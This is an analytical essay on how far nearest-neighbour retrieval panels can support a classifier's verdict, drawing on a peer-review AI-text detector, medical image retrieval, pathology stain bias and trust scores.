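Because the search always returns $k$ cases, a panel of five in the mole example would include case E, whose similarity to the new mole is 0.00. E is benign, so its vote would turn a two-two tie into a majority against melanoma. Weighting by cosine removes E's influence and puts melanoma ahead, at 52 per cent. But the weights reflect only how close the neighbours are relative to one another. If all five are equally distant, their weights are equal and the vote looks as decisive as it would if all five were close.

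The nearest stored cases may often be remote. Bloch's proof of the one-neighbour theorem uses the fact that a region with probability $P$ contains none of $N$ stored cases with probability $(1-P)^N$. If only one review in 10,000 were comparable to the one under suspicion, an index of 7,772 reviews would have a 46 per cent chance of containing no comparable review. It would hardly ever contain five.

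A minimum similarity would screen out such neighbours, but choosing one requires knowing what the scores mean. Văduva and colleagues report a mean similarity of 0.661 between human queries and their five nearest reviews, and 0.629 for AI queries. They take these figures to suggest that the two classes are about equally cohesive. These figures don't show whether the neighbours are close, because the paper doesn't report how similar unrelated reviews are.

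Trained models crowd their embeddings into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts can score well above zero, by an amount that depends on the model. The comparison would be easy if embeddings pointed evenly in all directions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) shows that the cosine of two random embeddings with $m$ numbers clusters around 0, with a spread of about $1/\sqrt m$. For 384 numbers the spread is 0.05, so unrelated texts would almost never reach a similarity of 0.66.

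Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave 24.5 per cent of the pairs a rating of at least 0.8. The share of pairs with a cosine that high varied enormously:

| Embedding model | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 17.5% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (used in the detector) | 26.9% |
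| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 41.8% |
| e5-base-v2 | 82.6% |
| gte-base | 84.5% |

A cosine near 0.8 corresponded to an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 for three of the models, including the detector's, but to only about 0.2 for the last two in the table. A threshold chosen for one model also can't be applied to another. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) treats 0.71 as a strong match with one small model, but another small model gives most pairs of distinct items a cosine near 0.85. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) uses yet another model, so its mean cosine of close to 0.8 between AI and human reviews can't be compared with the detector's 0.66.

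The detector's model did fairly well in Tacheny's test, but the test used short texts on everyday subjects. Reviews of machine-learning papers share a genre and much of their vocabulary, which probably raises the similarity of even unrelated reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) defines a measure that would help estimate this effect, the average cosine similarity between reviews of different papers.

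That average would still not be enough, because a neighbour is the best match out of thousands. Suppose, for illustration, that the similarities between unrelated reviews follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A score of 0.66 would then be unusually high for a pair chosen at random. But the highest of 7,772 such scores would typically be about 0.68, so a search through only unrelated reviews would typically produce a neighbour at least as close as the detector's average one. It is therefore more useful to compare a neighbour's score with the best-match scores of queries known to have no real counterpart in the index, which requires the whole distribution of unrelated similarities.

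Tacheny's remedy is to fit a rising curve that converts each model's cosines into human ratings. This makes the number on the screen easier to interpret but keeps the neighbours in the same order, so the panel shows the same cases with the same labels. The converted score estimates how similar two texts would seem to people, not whether they belong to the same class.

### What a sound vote establishes

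Suppose the neighbours are independent, correctly labelled, and much more similar to the new review than unrelated reviews would be. If four of the five are AI-written, the editor can estimate that about four-fifths of the stored reviews in this region of the index are labelled "AI-generated", with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. This estimate applies to the new review only if the reviews the journal receives have the same mix of classes in that region as the index does.

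## What the similarity score responds to

A vote among retrieved cases describes a region of the index, and the embedding model determines which cases fall in that region. The similarity score combines every property the embedding reflects into one number, and the model's training determines how much each property counts.

### How training sets the distances

Many embedding models learn from pairs. For each item $x$, the training data supply a partner $x^+$ that should end up close to it, along with a set of other candidates that should end up further away. Training tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. A common choice is

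$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(x,x^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(x,x_j)/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over all the candidates, including the partner, and $\tau$ is a small constant that controls how much the closest candidates dominate. The loss falls when the partner is closer to $x$ than the other candidates are. A property therefore helps lower the loss only if the partner shares it with $x$ and most other candidates don't. If every candidate has the property, it raises all the similarities equally and the loss stays the same.

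The peer-review detector uses the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose model card describes training of this kind on about a billion pairs of texts, such as questions with their answers. The other candidates were random texts from the same data. A model can usually find the answer to a question about sourdough among random texts by picking the one about bread. This training therefore strongly favours shared topic, and it does not specifically train the model to separate texts by who wrote them.

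An image classifier usually learns without pairs. It converts a photograph into an embedding $f(x)$ and gives each class $c$ the score $w_c\cdot f(x)$, where $w_c$ is a list of weights for that class. Training adjusts the embeddings and the weights until the right class usually scores highest, and any property that separates the training classes can help. If most photographs labelled "parachute" show a lot of sky and few others do, recording sky in the embedding helps the classifier recognize that class. Researchers call a property a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means.

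Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, show how much the network's training matters. They identified birds in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, by a vote among the 20 nearest labelled photographs. The vote was right 54.72 per cent of the time when the embeddings came from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection covering a thousand varied classes of objects and animals. It was right 85.46 per cent of the time when they came from the same type of network trained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Both tests used the same labelled birds and voting rule.

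### The ibex and the parachutes

An ImageNet photograph in the same paper shows an ibex, a wild mountain goat, against clouds and blue sky. Its nearest neighbours included many parachute scenes with similar skies, and the vote classed it as a parachute.

Part of the reason is how the network reduces a picture to one embedding. It divides the picture into a grid of 49 patches, computes 2,048 numbers for each, and averages them. A small animal contributes little to that average. Suppose, for illustration, that the ibex covers 4 patches and sky the other 45, while a parachute scene has 5 patches of parachute and 44 of sky. If patches of one kind have identical embeddings of length 1, and those of different kinds are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two pictures is

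$$\frac{45\times44}{\sqrt{4^2+45^2}\,\sqrt{5^2+44^2}}\approx0.99$$

A second ibex that fills 15 patches in front of 34 patches of rock would have a similarity of only 0.04 to the first. Real patches are less clear-cut, but the averaging works the same way.

Nguyen and colleagues corrected this error by comparing patches. Their method first retrieves the 50 photographs most similar to the new one as whole images. For each patch of the new photograph, it finds the corresponding patch in each of the 50, then keeps only the patches that a similarity map marks as important. It rescores each stored photograph by summing its five best patch similarities, then takes a vote among the 20 photographs with the highest scores. For the ibex, most of the matching patches lay on the animal, so other ibexes moved up the ranking and the vote gave the right answer. This could work only because the first 50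 photographs included some ibexes.

The method's overall effect was much smaller than this example suggests. On a set of mostly artworks, it raised accuracy from 36.18 to 37.62 per cent, but on ordinary ImageNet photographs accuracy fell from 74.77 to 74.40 per cent, and on the birds it fell from 85.46 to 83.27 per cent. A version that compared up to five body parts used in bird guides, such as the beak and tail, did even worse on the birds, at 81.54 per cent. The whole picture evidently contains useful information that five patches miss. Some of it may be in the background, since a bird's habitat is a clue to its species, and this clue works as long as new photographs show the same habitats as the old ones.

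### Picking the right species from a shortlist

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested whether similarity can separate classes that look alike. They started with a bird classifier that was 85.83 per cent accurate on CUB. Classifiers this accurate nearly always have the right species among their ten most probable (the paper reports 98.63 per cent). For each of the ten species, the team took the training photograph nearest to the new one, then re-ranked the species by how similar these photographs were to the new one, without using the classifier's own scores.

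| Measure used for re-ranking | Right species ranked first |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the classifier's whole-image features | 60.20% |
| Patch-by-patch distance in the classifier's features | 54.83% |
| Small network trained on pairs of photographs | 83.76% |
| Full comparator trained on pairs of photographs | 87.72% |

Re-ranking by cosine similarity was much worse than keeping the classifier's order, even though the features came from the classifier. One likely reason is that the classifier, unlike cosine similarity, weights the 2,048 numbers separately for each species, so it can give little weight to those that reflect background or pose.

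The comparator is a network that estimates whether two photographs show the same species. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained it by pairing each training photograph with its nearest neighbours from its own species ("same" pairs) and with the nearest photographs from other species that the classifier considered probable ("different" pairs). When they took the "different" pairs from random species instead, accuracy fell from 88.59 to 86.55 per cent in a system that multiplied the comparator's scores by the classifier's. This fits the logic of the loss above, because general colour and shape are enough to tell a tern from a random bird but not to tell one tern species from another.

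The figure of 60.20 per cent needs some care, because a vote among 20 neighbours, using cosine similarity in what appear to be the same features, was right 85.46 per cent of the time. Re-ranking by the single nearest photograph of each species is close to the one-neighbour rule, which is noisier than a larger vote. But a gap of 25 points is more than one would expect from noise alone, and the paper doesn't explain it. The features clearly contain a lot of information about species, but the ranking of individual look-alikes seems unreliable, and a panel with three photographs depends on that ranking.

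A trained comparator does not always work better than cosine similarity. On a collection of 120 dog breeds, a vote among neighbours was right 82.33 per cent of the time when the comparator chose them and 85.56 per cent when cosine similarity did.

### Shared words and missed negations

Texts can also be similar but need different labels. "Coffee stunts growth" and "Coffee does not stunt growth" share a topic and most of their words, but a fact-checker would label the first false and the second true. If a search treats them as near-duplicates, the nearest stored claim may have a label that is wrong for the claim being checked.

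*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) reports that retrieval by embeddings underperforms on queries that contain negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes NevIR, a standard test of this weakness. Each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, one relevant to each query. A program gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Matching the general topic does not help, because both documents share it.

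*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested negation on a larger scale, by adding documents that a language model had rewritten to deny facts in the originals. A good search should return both the facts and their denials. The share of facts covered by the first 20 results fell in all six collections, by between 0.05 and 0.27. In RAGTIME, one of the six, it fell by 0.20 for BM25, a standard word-matching method, and by 0.23 and 0.24 for two recent embedding models. Some of the fall was probably inevitable, because the same 20 results had more facts to cover. But the embedding models usually lost more than BM25, so the problem is not limited to word matching.

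*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that embedding-based retrieval favours short passages, information near the start of a passage, and exact word matches with the query, sometimes over passages that contain the answer. When the researchers compared a sentence containing the answer with the same sentence followed by the rest of its document, the sentence alone tended to score higher. They think the extra text dilutes the answer when the model compresses the whole document into one embedding.

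Some retrieval models also favour expected answers. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrieval models on factual questions, using passages that differed only in the answer they named. Each model gave higher scores to passages naming an answer it rated as likely, even when the passage stated the wrong relation, as if the query asked where somebody died and the passage said where they were born. A search with this bias may find more support for a familiar answer than for an equally correct but unfamiliar one.

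### Scans that look alike to radiologists

Because similarity scores can respond to the wrong things, some developers ask experts whether the retrieved cases really look similar. Choe, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with chest CT scans in *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*. Their system describes each scan by measurements of the lungs, including the extent of emphysema (destroyed lung tissue) and the thickness of the airway walls, so a reader can at least see what counts as similar. For each of 50 new scans, they retrieved five neighbours from an index of 600. Two radiologists then rated the resemblance from 1 to 5, where 4 meant that two or three features were similar and 5 meant that all were.

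Two radiologists gave 64.8 per cent of the retrieved scans a rating of 4 or 5. The share fell from 81 per cent for the nearest neighbour to 50 per cent for the fifth. One radiologist gave high ratings to 53.2 per cent of the scans and the other to 76.4 per cent.

The index contained an earlier scan of every query patient, chosen because the lungs had not visibly changed since. The search returned this scan in its top five results for about 34 of the 50 patients, so roughly one in seven retrieved scans came from the query patient. Even if both radiologists rated all of these scans highly, the rate of high ratings among the remaining scans was still 59 per cent, so most of the resemblance was between scans of different people.

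But the ratings cannot show whether similar scans share a disease, because every patient in the study had obstructive lung disease. Even a scan drawn at random from the index would have had the same label. Choe and colleagues suggest that similar past patients could help doctors predict how a treatment will work, but they had no outcome data to test this.

Oosawa, Kurosaki and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT*, measured both how closely retrieved scans resembled the query scan and whether their labels matched. One label recorded whether the patient had an interstitial lung disease, a the group of diseases that inflame or scar lung tissue, and the other recorded whether the scan showed usual interstitial pneumonia (UIP), a pattern of lung scarring. The last column below is derived from the makeup of their index of 301 labelled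 cases.

| Query | Mean resemblance (out of 5) | Neighbours with the same label | Expected from a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstitial disease | 4.50 | 94% | 61% |
| Other lung disease | 4.17 | 64% | 39% |
| With UIP | 4.86 | 86% | 30% |
| Without UIP | 4.09 | 83% | 70% |

The neighbours of patients with other lung diseases still looked "somewhat similar" on average, but more than a third of them had the wrong label. For one patient with tuberculosis and one with aspiration pneumonia, all five neighbours had interstitial diseases. Oosawa and colleagues point out that tuberculosis can produce the same patterns on a scan as some interstitial diseases. In such a case, a radiologist might find the neighbours convincing even though they have a different kind of disease from the patient.

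The two UIP rows have almost the same label agreement, but a random draw would already match 70 per cent of the time for patients without UIP. The search improved on a random draw by 56 percentage points for patients with UIP and by only 13 for those without it.

The resemblance and label columns come from different searches, so they don't describe the same neighbours. The resemblance scores come from 70 queries against 2,058 scans, while each label figure comes from 25 queries against the 301 labelled cases. An engineer who worked on the system assigned the resemblance scores without seeing the diagnoses. Oosawa and colleagues chose an engineer because a physician's idea of the diagnosis might influence how similar two scans seemed.

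Resemblance can be highly informative about some diseases. Baldi, Murace and colleagues (2009), in *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, searched 24,804 close-up photographs of skin lesions by colour and texture alone. For one type of melanoma, 76.6 per cent of the five nearest photographs had the same diagnosis, although that type made up 0.18 per cent of the collection. This figure may be inflated because some matches could be other photographs of the same lesion. The collection had 288 photographs of 94 melanomas, and the paper doesn't mention excluding such matches. Basal cell carcinomas had much less duplication, with 60 photographs of 55 lesions, and their figure was 40.0 per cent, still far above their 0.21 per cent share of the collection.

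Baldi and colleagues nevertheless warn that these percentages do not measure diagnostic accuracy. Borderline lesions, they write, often have look-alikes with a different diagnosis.

### Tissue slides grouped by hospital

The clearest measurements of surface similarity come from pathology, where doctors diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves traces in the image that are unrelated to the patient. Many pathology systems now use foundation models, large networks whose embeddings serve many tasks.

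de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five hospitals or other tissue suppliers. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours and calculated

$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same hospital}}$$

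Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the hospital from its embedding with 99.3 per cent accuracy but the cancer type with only 83 per cent.

They also examined the mistakes, which matter most for an evidence panel. When a vote among neighbours named the wrong cancer type, they checked where the neighbours that voted for it came from. If the hospital had no influence, one in five of these neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the query. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest ones did. A pathologist who saw these neighbours might well have found them similar to the query, since they shared its stain.

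A neighbour that matches in both cancer type and hospital counts on both sides of that ratio, which pulls it towards 1. PathoROB, a later benchmark, counts only the neighbours that match in one respect:

$$RI=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

Here $SO$ is the number of neighbours with the same class from another hospital, and $OS$ is the number with another class from the same hospital. With two classes and two hospitals in equal numbers, an embedding that encoded neither class nor hospital would score 0.5. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

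BIFOLD, a Berlin machine-learning institute that helped develop the benchmark, says that the hospital could be identified from these models' embeddings with 88–98 per cent accuracy. It also describes a classifier that called a clearly malignant patch normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. If an evidence panel used the same embeddings, the patch's neighbours could easily be normal tissue from the same hospital, which would seem to support the wrong classification.

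Whole slides show the same effect. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a vote among a stomach slide's 15 nearest neighbours identified its hospital 91.0 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for always guessing the most common hospital. When the researchers subtracted each hospital's average embedding from its slides, the figure fell to 70.9 per cent. Stronger corrections removed more of the hospital's influence but didn't improve the classifier's results, and the paper concludes that what remained was irrelevant to the classifier's task. It may still matter to a panel, because cosine similarity, unlike a classifier, cannot give hospital traces little weight. For the same reason, although several models in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* classified soft-tissue tumours fairly reliably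 across stains and scanners, their nearest neighbours may not be equally reliable.

Further training can remove much of the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used a public collection of images showing the same tissue under many combinations of scanner and stain to train models to match a patch with its counterpart from another combination. All the wrong candidates also came from that other combination, so the models could not use scanner or stain to pick the right one. The PathoROB index rose for all seven models, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. These scores may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training.

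Averaged over the benchmark's three datasets, the accuracy of a vote among neighbours changed by only −0.5 to +0.3 percentage points, depending on the model. An ordinary test of label agreement would therefore have detected almost none of the improvement, and it would not have detected the original fault either.

### Holding the suspected feature constant

A builder who suspects that a feature such as hospital drives the search can check by repeating the search while controlling for that feature. The builder takes queries whose class is known and records how often their neighbours share that class, first searching all stored cases, then only those from the query's own hospital, and then only those from other hospitals.

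Suppose hospital A supplied 90 tumour patches and 10 normal ones, hospital B supplied the reverse, and the queries come in the same proportions. The table shows how often neighbours would share the query's label under two extreme embeddings.

| Cases searched | Random draw | Embedding reflects only the hospital | Embedding reflects only the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 50% | 82% | 100% |
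| Same hospital only | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| Other hospital only | 18% | 18% | 100% |

Across the whole index, the embedding that encodes nothing about disease reaches 82 per cent agreement, which looks far better than chance. Within one hospital it also reaches 82 per cent, but so does a random draw. Restricting the search changes the base rates, so the builder has to compare each restricted search with a random draw from the same restricted set, where any remaining advantage cannot come from the hospital.

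With more than two hospitals, searching only within the query's own hospital is the stricter test, since some of the others may use the same scanner. Every restriction also shrinks the index, which makes the nearest remaining cases more distant and could lower agreement by itself. To allow for this, the builder can remove the same number of cases at random, keeping the same mix of classes, and measure how far agreement falls.

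Near-duplicates also need to be excluded. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) excluded every patch from the query's own slide when searching for neighbours. The researchers also built three training sets in which the link between hospital and diagnosis was absent, moderate or complete, to see how a classifier's performance changed as the hospital became a more reliable shortcut to the diagnosis.

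For text, the builder can restrict the search to cases on the same topic and of similar length, and repeat this for any other feature that seems suspicious. The test covers only features that somebody has thought of and recorded. It also requires stored cases from both classes that share the feature, and in the peer-review detector's index, no cases from the two classes share the year of the paper.

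## When agreement between neighbours and classifier is new evidence

Neighbours may add no evidence for a classifier's verdict even if they usually share the case's true class after a builder has controlled for hospital or topic. How much they add depends mostly on how often they agree with the classifier when it is wrong.

### The odds before and after the neighbour

Let $H$ be the statement that a review is AI-written and $\bar H$ the statement that a person wrote it. Let $V$ mean that the classifier flags the review as AI-written, and $A$ that its nearest neighbour has the label "AI-generated". Bayes' rule gives the probability of $H$ once the editor has seen both:

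$$P(H\mid V,A)=\frac{P(A\mid H,V)\,P(H\mid V)}{P(A\mid V)}$$

The formula for $\bar H$ has the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

$$\frac{P(H\mid V,A)}{P(\bar H\mid V,A)}=\frac{P(H\mid V)}{P(\bar H\mid V)}\times\frac{P(A\mid H,V)}{P(A\mid\bar H,V)}$$

Once the classifier has flagged an item, seeing an AI-labelled neighbour multiplies the odds that the flag is correct by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the share of correct flags that have such a neighbour divided by the share of false flags that have one.

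Văduva and colleagues report neither share. In their retrieval test, the nearest neighbour was AI-labelled for 90 per cent of AI reviews and, if every query returned a neighbour, for 9 per cent of human reviews. We can use the ratio of these figures, 10, in the formula only if we assume conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a human or an AI wrote a review, the classifier's verdict doesn't help us predict the neighbour's label.

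The effect of this assumption is clearest with their weakest classifier, logistic regression. It flagged 577 of 600 AI reviews in the test set (96.2 per cent) and 211 of 1,732 human ones (12.2 per cent). Suppose a journal receives 10,000 reviews, 5 per cent of them AI-written.

| | AI-written | Human-written | Share AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 481 | 1,157 | 29% |
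| Flagged, AI neighbour, errors independent | 433 | 104 | 81% |
| Flagged, human neighbour, errors independent | 48 | 1,053 | 4% |
| Flagged, AI neighbour, neighbours agree with 90% of false flags | 433 | 1,042 | 29% |

If the classifier and the neighbours make independent errors, a flag that was probably wrong becomes probably right when the neighbour is AI-labelled, and a human-labelled neighbour nearly clears the reviewer. If neighbours agree with false flags as often as with correct ones, an AI-labelled neighbour leaves the probability that the flag is correct at 29 per cent. The panel looks the same in both situations, so the editor cannot tell from it which one applies.

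Between these extremes, the benefit falls quickly as neighbours agree with more of the false flags. If they agreed with 30 per cent of them, a matching neighbour would raise the probability to 55 per cent. If they agreed with half, it would raise it to only 43 per cent. An editor who sees three AI-labelled neighbours can multiply the odds by 10 three times only if the three are separate observations.

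### How two programs come to share mistakes

Conditional independence can fail even if neither program has any access to the other. It is enough that some reviews are hard for both.

Suppose that one human review in ten follows a modern template and concerns a recent topic. The logistic classifier flags 80 per cent of these modern reviews and 4.7 per cent of other human reviews. The nearest neighbour is AI-labelled for 60 per cent of the modern reviews and 3.3 per cent of the others. Overall, the classifier still flags 12.2 per cent of human reviews and the neighbour is AI-labelled for 9 per cent, so both programs match their published error rates. But about two-thirds of the false flags now fall on modern reviews, where the neighbour is often wrong too. The neighbour is AI-labelled for about 40 per cent of all false flags, so a matching neighbour raises the probability that a flagged review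 is AI-written to 48 per cent instead of 81.

These numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect something similar with the detector, because all the human reviews in its corpus are from 2016 and 2017. The two programs could also make the same errors less often than chance would predict, which would raise the neighbour's ratio above 10. That seems unlikely when both rely on the same 7,772 reviews.

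### When the classifier is almost always right

XGBoost, the classifier with 99.61 per cent accuracy, flagged 595 of the 600 AI reviews and 4 of the 1,732 human ones. If those error rates held at the same journal, 96 per cent of its flags would be correct before anyone looked at a neighbour. If the classifier's errors were also independent of the neighbours' errors, a matching neighbour would raise this to 99.6 per cent.

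Disagreement could change the editor's mind more than agreement could, but most disagreements would be false alarms. Under independence, we would expect about 223 disagreements in the test set. The neighbour would be wrong in about 215 of them (96 per cent), because neighbours err much more often than XGBoost. The share depends on the verdict and the base rate. At the journal with 5 per cent AI reviews, a flag with a human-labelled neighbour would still be right 71 per cent of the time, which is low enough to justify a second look before accusing anyone. A "human" verdict with an AI-labelled neighbour would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, so checking every such case would mean reading about 850 reviews to find about four errors.

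This again assumes independence, which can't be tested with the published error rates. If neighbours agreed with all four of XGBoost's false flags, the overall share of human reviews with an AI-labelled neighbour would be only 0.2 percentage points higher than if they agreed with none. Looking up the neighbours of those four reviews would help only a little. Even if all four had human-labelled neighbours, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of false flags that neighbours agree with would run from 0 to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 instead of 10.

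### How closely the neighbours depend on the classifier

Without those measurements, a system's design gives some indication of how likely shared mistakes are. The table starts with the design in which the neighbours depend most on the verdict.

| Source of the neighbours | Can a label contradict the verdict? | How a wrong verdict can get matching neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Only cases from the predicted class | No | The verdict selects the labels |
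| All classes, searched with the classifier's own embeddings | Yes | The embedding that misled the classifier also steers the search |
| All classes, searched with a separate embedding model, same labelled data | Yes | Both programs pick up the same peculiarities of the data |
| Separately collected and labelled cases | Yes | Both collections happen to share a misleading feature |

If a system shows only cases from the predicted class, their labels always match the prediction, whether it is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio of this agreement is exactly 1. How closely the cases resemble the new one can still be informative. For example, if a classifier labels a dog as a seaplane, even the most similar seaplane will probably not look much like the dog.

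*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in the same space. CLIP classifies a photograph by finding the class name whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. For each class, the researchers averaged the embeddings of 16 labelled photographs to make a prototype. They scored each prediction by adding CLIP's confidence to the similarity between the photograph and the predicted class's prototype. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over ten datasets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would give 50 per cent.

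| Confidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CLIP's confidence alone | 82.20% |
| With similarity in CLIP's own image embeddings | 84.71% |
| With similarity in MoCo v2 embeddings | 84.40% |
| With similarity in DINOv2 embeddings | 86.98% |

The prototype's label always matched the verdict, so all of the improvement came from how close the photograph was to the prototype. A separate embedding model was not necessarily better than CLIP's own, as the MoCo v2 result shows. CLIP was also unusual because it had learned from web captions and not from these labelled photographs, so the photographs added information it lacked. A classifier already trained on them would have less to gain.

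The source of the labelled cases also mattered. In a test on Waterbirds, a dataset whose training photographs contain a misleading correlation, prototypes made from held-out test photographs raised the AUROC from 76.65 per cent, for CLIP's confidence, to 79.80 per cent. Prototypes made from the training photographs raised it by less. This is some support for collecting the index separately, although the held-out photographs came from the same dataset rather than an independent collection.

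### A test that rewards agreement

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, make agreement a requirement for methods that explain a prediction by showing a similar training example. A method passes their proposed "identical class test" on a given case if the top example has the class that the classifier predicted. They argue that an explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" looks faulty, and that people who see it may start to ignore a classifier even when it is right.

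The test is reasonable if the purpose is to explain what the classifier did. Hanawa and colleagues describe it as a minimal check of plausibility, meaning whether an explanation can convince users. But it compares the example's class with the predicted class, not the true one, so to pass, a method must produce a matching example even when the prediction is wrong.

Cosine similarity in the network's last hidden layer passed for 88.8 per cent of cases on average. The best method passed for 99.6 per cent. It compares gradients, which describe how the model's settings would have to change to fit each example better. For a simple linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that the similarity between two cases is

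$$R=\cos(r,r')\times\cos(x,x')$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs and $r$ and $r'$ are the residuals, the classifier's probabilities minus the labels. For the new case, the method uses the predicted class as the label.

With two classes, this turns the comparison into a filter by class. Suppose the classifier gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog. The predicted label is (1, 0), so the residual is (−0.2, 0.2). A stored cat with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has the residual (−0.3, 0.3), which points the same way, so $\cos(r,r')$ is 1. A stored dog with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 has the residual (0.4, −0.4), so the cosine is −1. Among stored photographs whose inputs are at all similar to the new one, every cat therefore ranks above every dog. If the classifier had labelled the new photograph a dog, the dogs would have ranked first.

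How often the top example agrees with the classifier limits how much such a method can add. If a verdict is right with probability $p$ and the example agrees with it in a share $a$ of cases, agreement can raise the probability to at most $p/a$, and only if every disagreement falls on a wrong verdict. For a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time, an example that agrees in 99.6 per cent of cases can raise the probability to at most 80.3 per cent. If the example agrees in 88.8 per cent of cases, the limit is 90 per cent.

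Hanawa and colleagues also require that the ranking of examples change when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one, because an explanation should depend on the model it explains. The peer-review detector's panel would fail this test, because its neighbours stay the same whichever classifier produces the verdict. This makes the neighbours less suitable for explaining the verdict but more useful as a second line of evidence. A designer who wants the panel to serve both purposes probably needs two sets of neighbours.

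### Neighbours inside the network

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, searched with the classifier's own embeddings but tried to limit how much this made the neighbours depend on the classifier. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a new embedding. If the network misclassifies a panda as a school bus, they reason, some layer must have moved the panda towards the buses. Its neighbours at earlier layers may still be pandas.

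Their method finds the 75 nearest training cases at every layer. For each candidate class $j$, it counts the neighbours at all layers whose label is not $j$, and calls this number the nonconformity $\alpha(x,j)$. It then compares the count with those of a held-out calibration set $A$, for which it uses the true labels:

$$p_j(x)=\frac{\text{calibration cases with nonconformity}\ \ge\alpha(x,j)}{\text{all calibration cases}}$$

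The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_j$, and that value is the prediction's credibility. If 100 neighbours of a new image contradict the predicted class, and only 60 of 750 calibration images had at least that many contradicting neighbours, the credibility is 8 per cent, so the training data offer little support for any class.

Credibility was most useful for images unlike the training data. On altered images and images from unfamiliar classes, it fell below 10 per cent, while the network's own confidence was between 20 and 50 per cent. For ordinary images, the neighbours changed little. On house numbers, for example, the network was right 90.6 per cent of the time and the neighbour method 90.9 per cent. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two made the same mistakes, but both used the same layers and training labels. The neighbours also produce this method's verdict, so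 they add no separate support for it.

### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, kept the classifier's verdict separate and asked whether labelled cases could identify its mistakes. Their trust score is

$$\xi=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

The trust score is the distance from a new case to the nearest case of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest case of the predicted class. Both distances are measured after removing a fraction of each class's most isolated cases, which may be outliers. If the closest remaining melanoma is 0.2 away from a new mole and the closest benign mole is 0.5 away, the verdict "melanoma" has a trust score of 2.5, while "benign" would have scored 0.4. A score below 1 means that the nearest remaining case belongs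 to a different class from the one the classifier predicted.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. The proof assumes that a case clearly closer to one class is more likely to belong to it. Even the best possible classifier is often wrong where classes overlap, so a verdict can score highly and still be false. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025), which applies the score to sets of candidate classes, describes the guarantee the same way.

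In their experiments, the score beat the classifier's own confidence on five small benchmark datasets. Its advantage shrank as they trained a digit-recognition network for longer and the network became more accurate. The score brought little or no improvement on larger image datasets, and the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, was essentially negative.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, also compared the trust score with confidence, and added a model that learns to combine neighbours with the classifier's output. The figures are AUROC, as above.

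| Data and classifier | Classifier's confidence | Trust score | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition, logistic regression | 85.28% | 95.75% | 99.08% |
| Letter recognition, random forest | 93.94% | 90.96% | 96.45% |
| Credit-card default, logistic regression | 65.19% | 61.61% | 67.60% |
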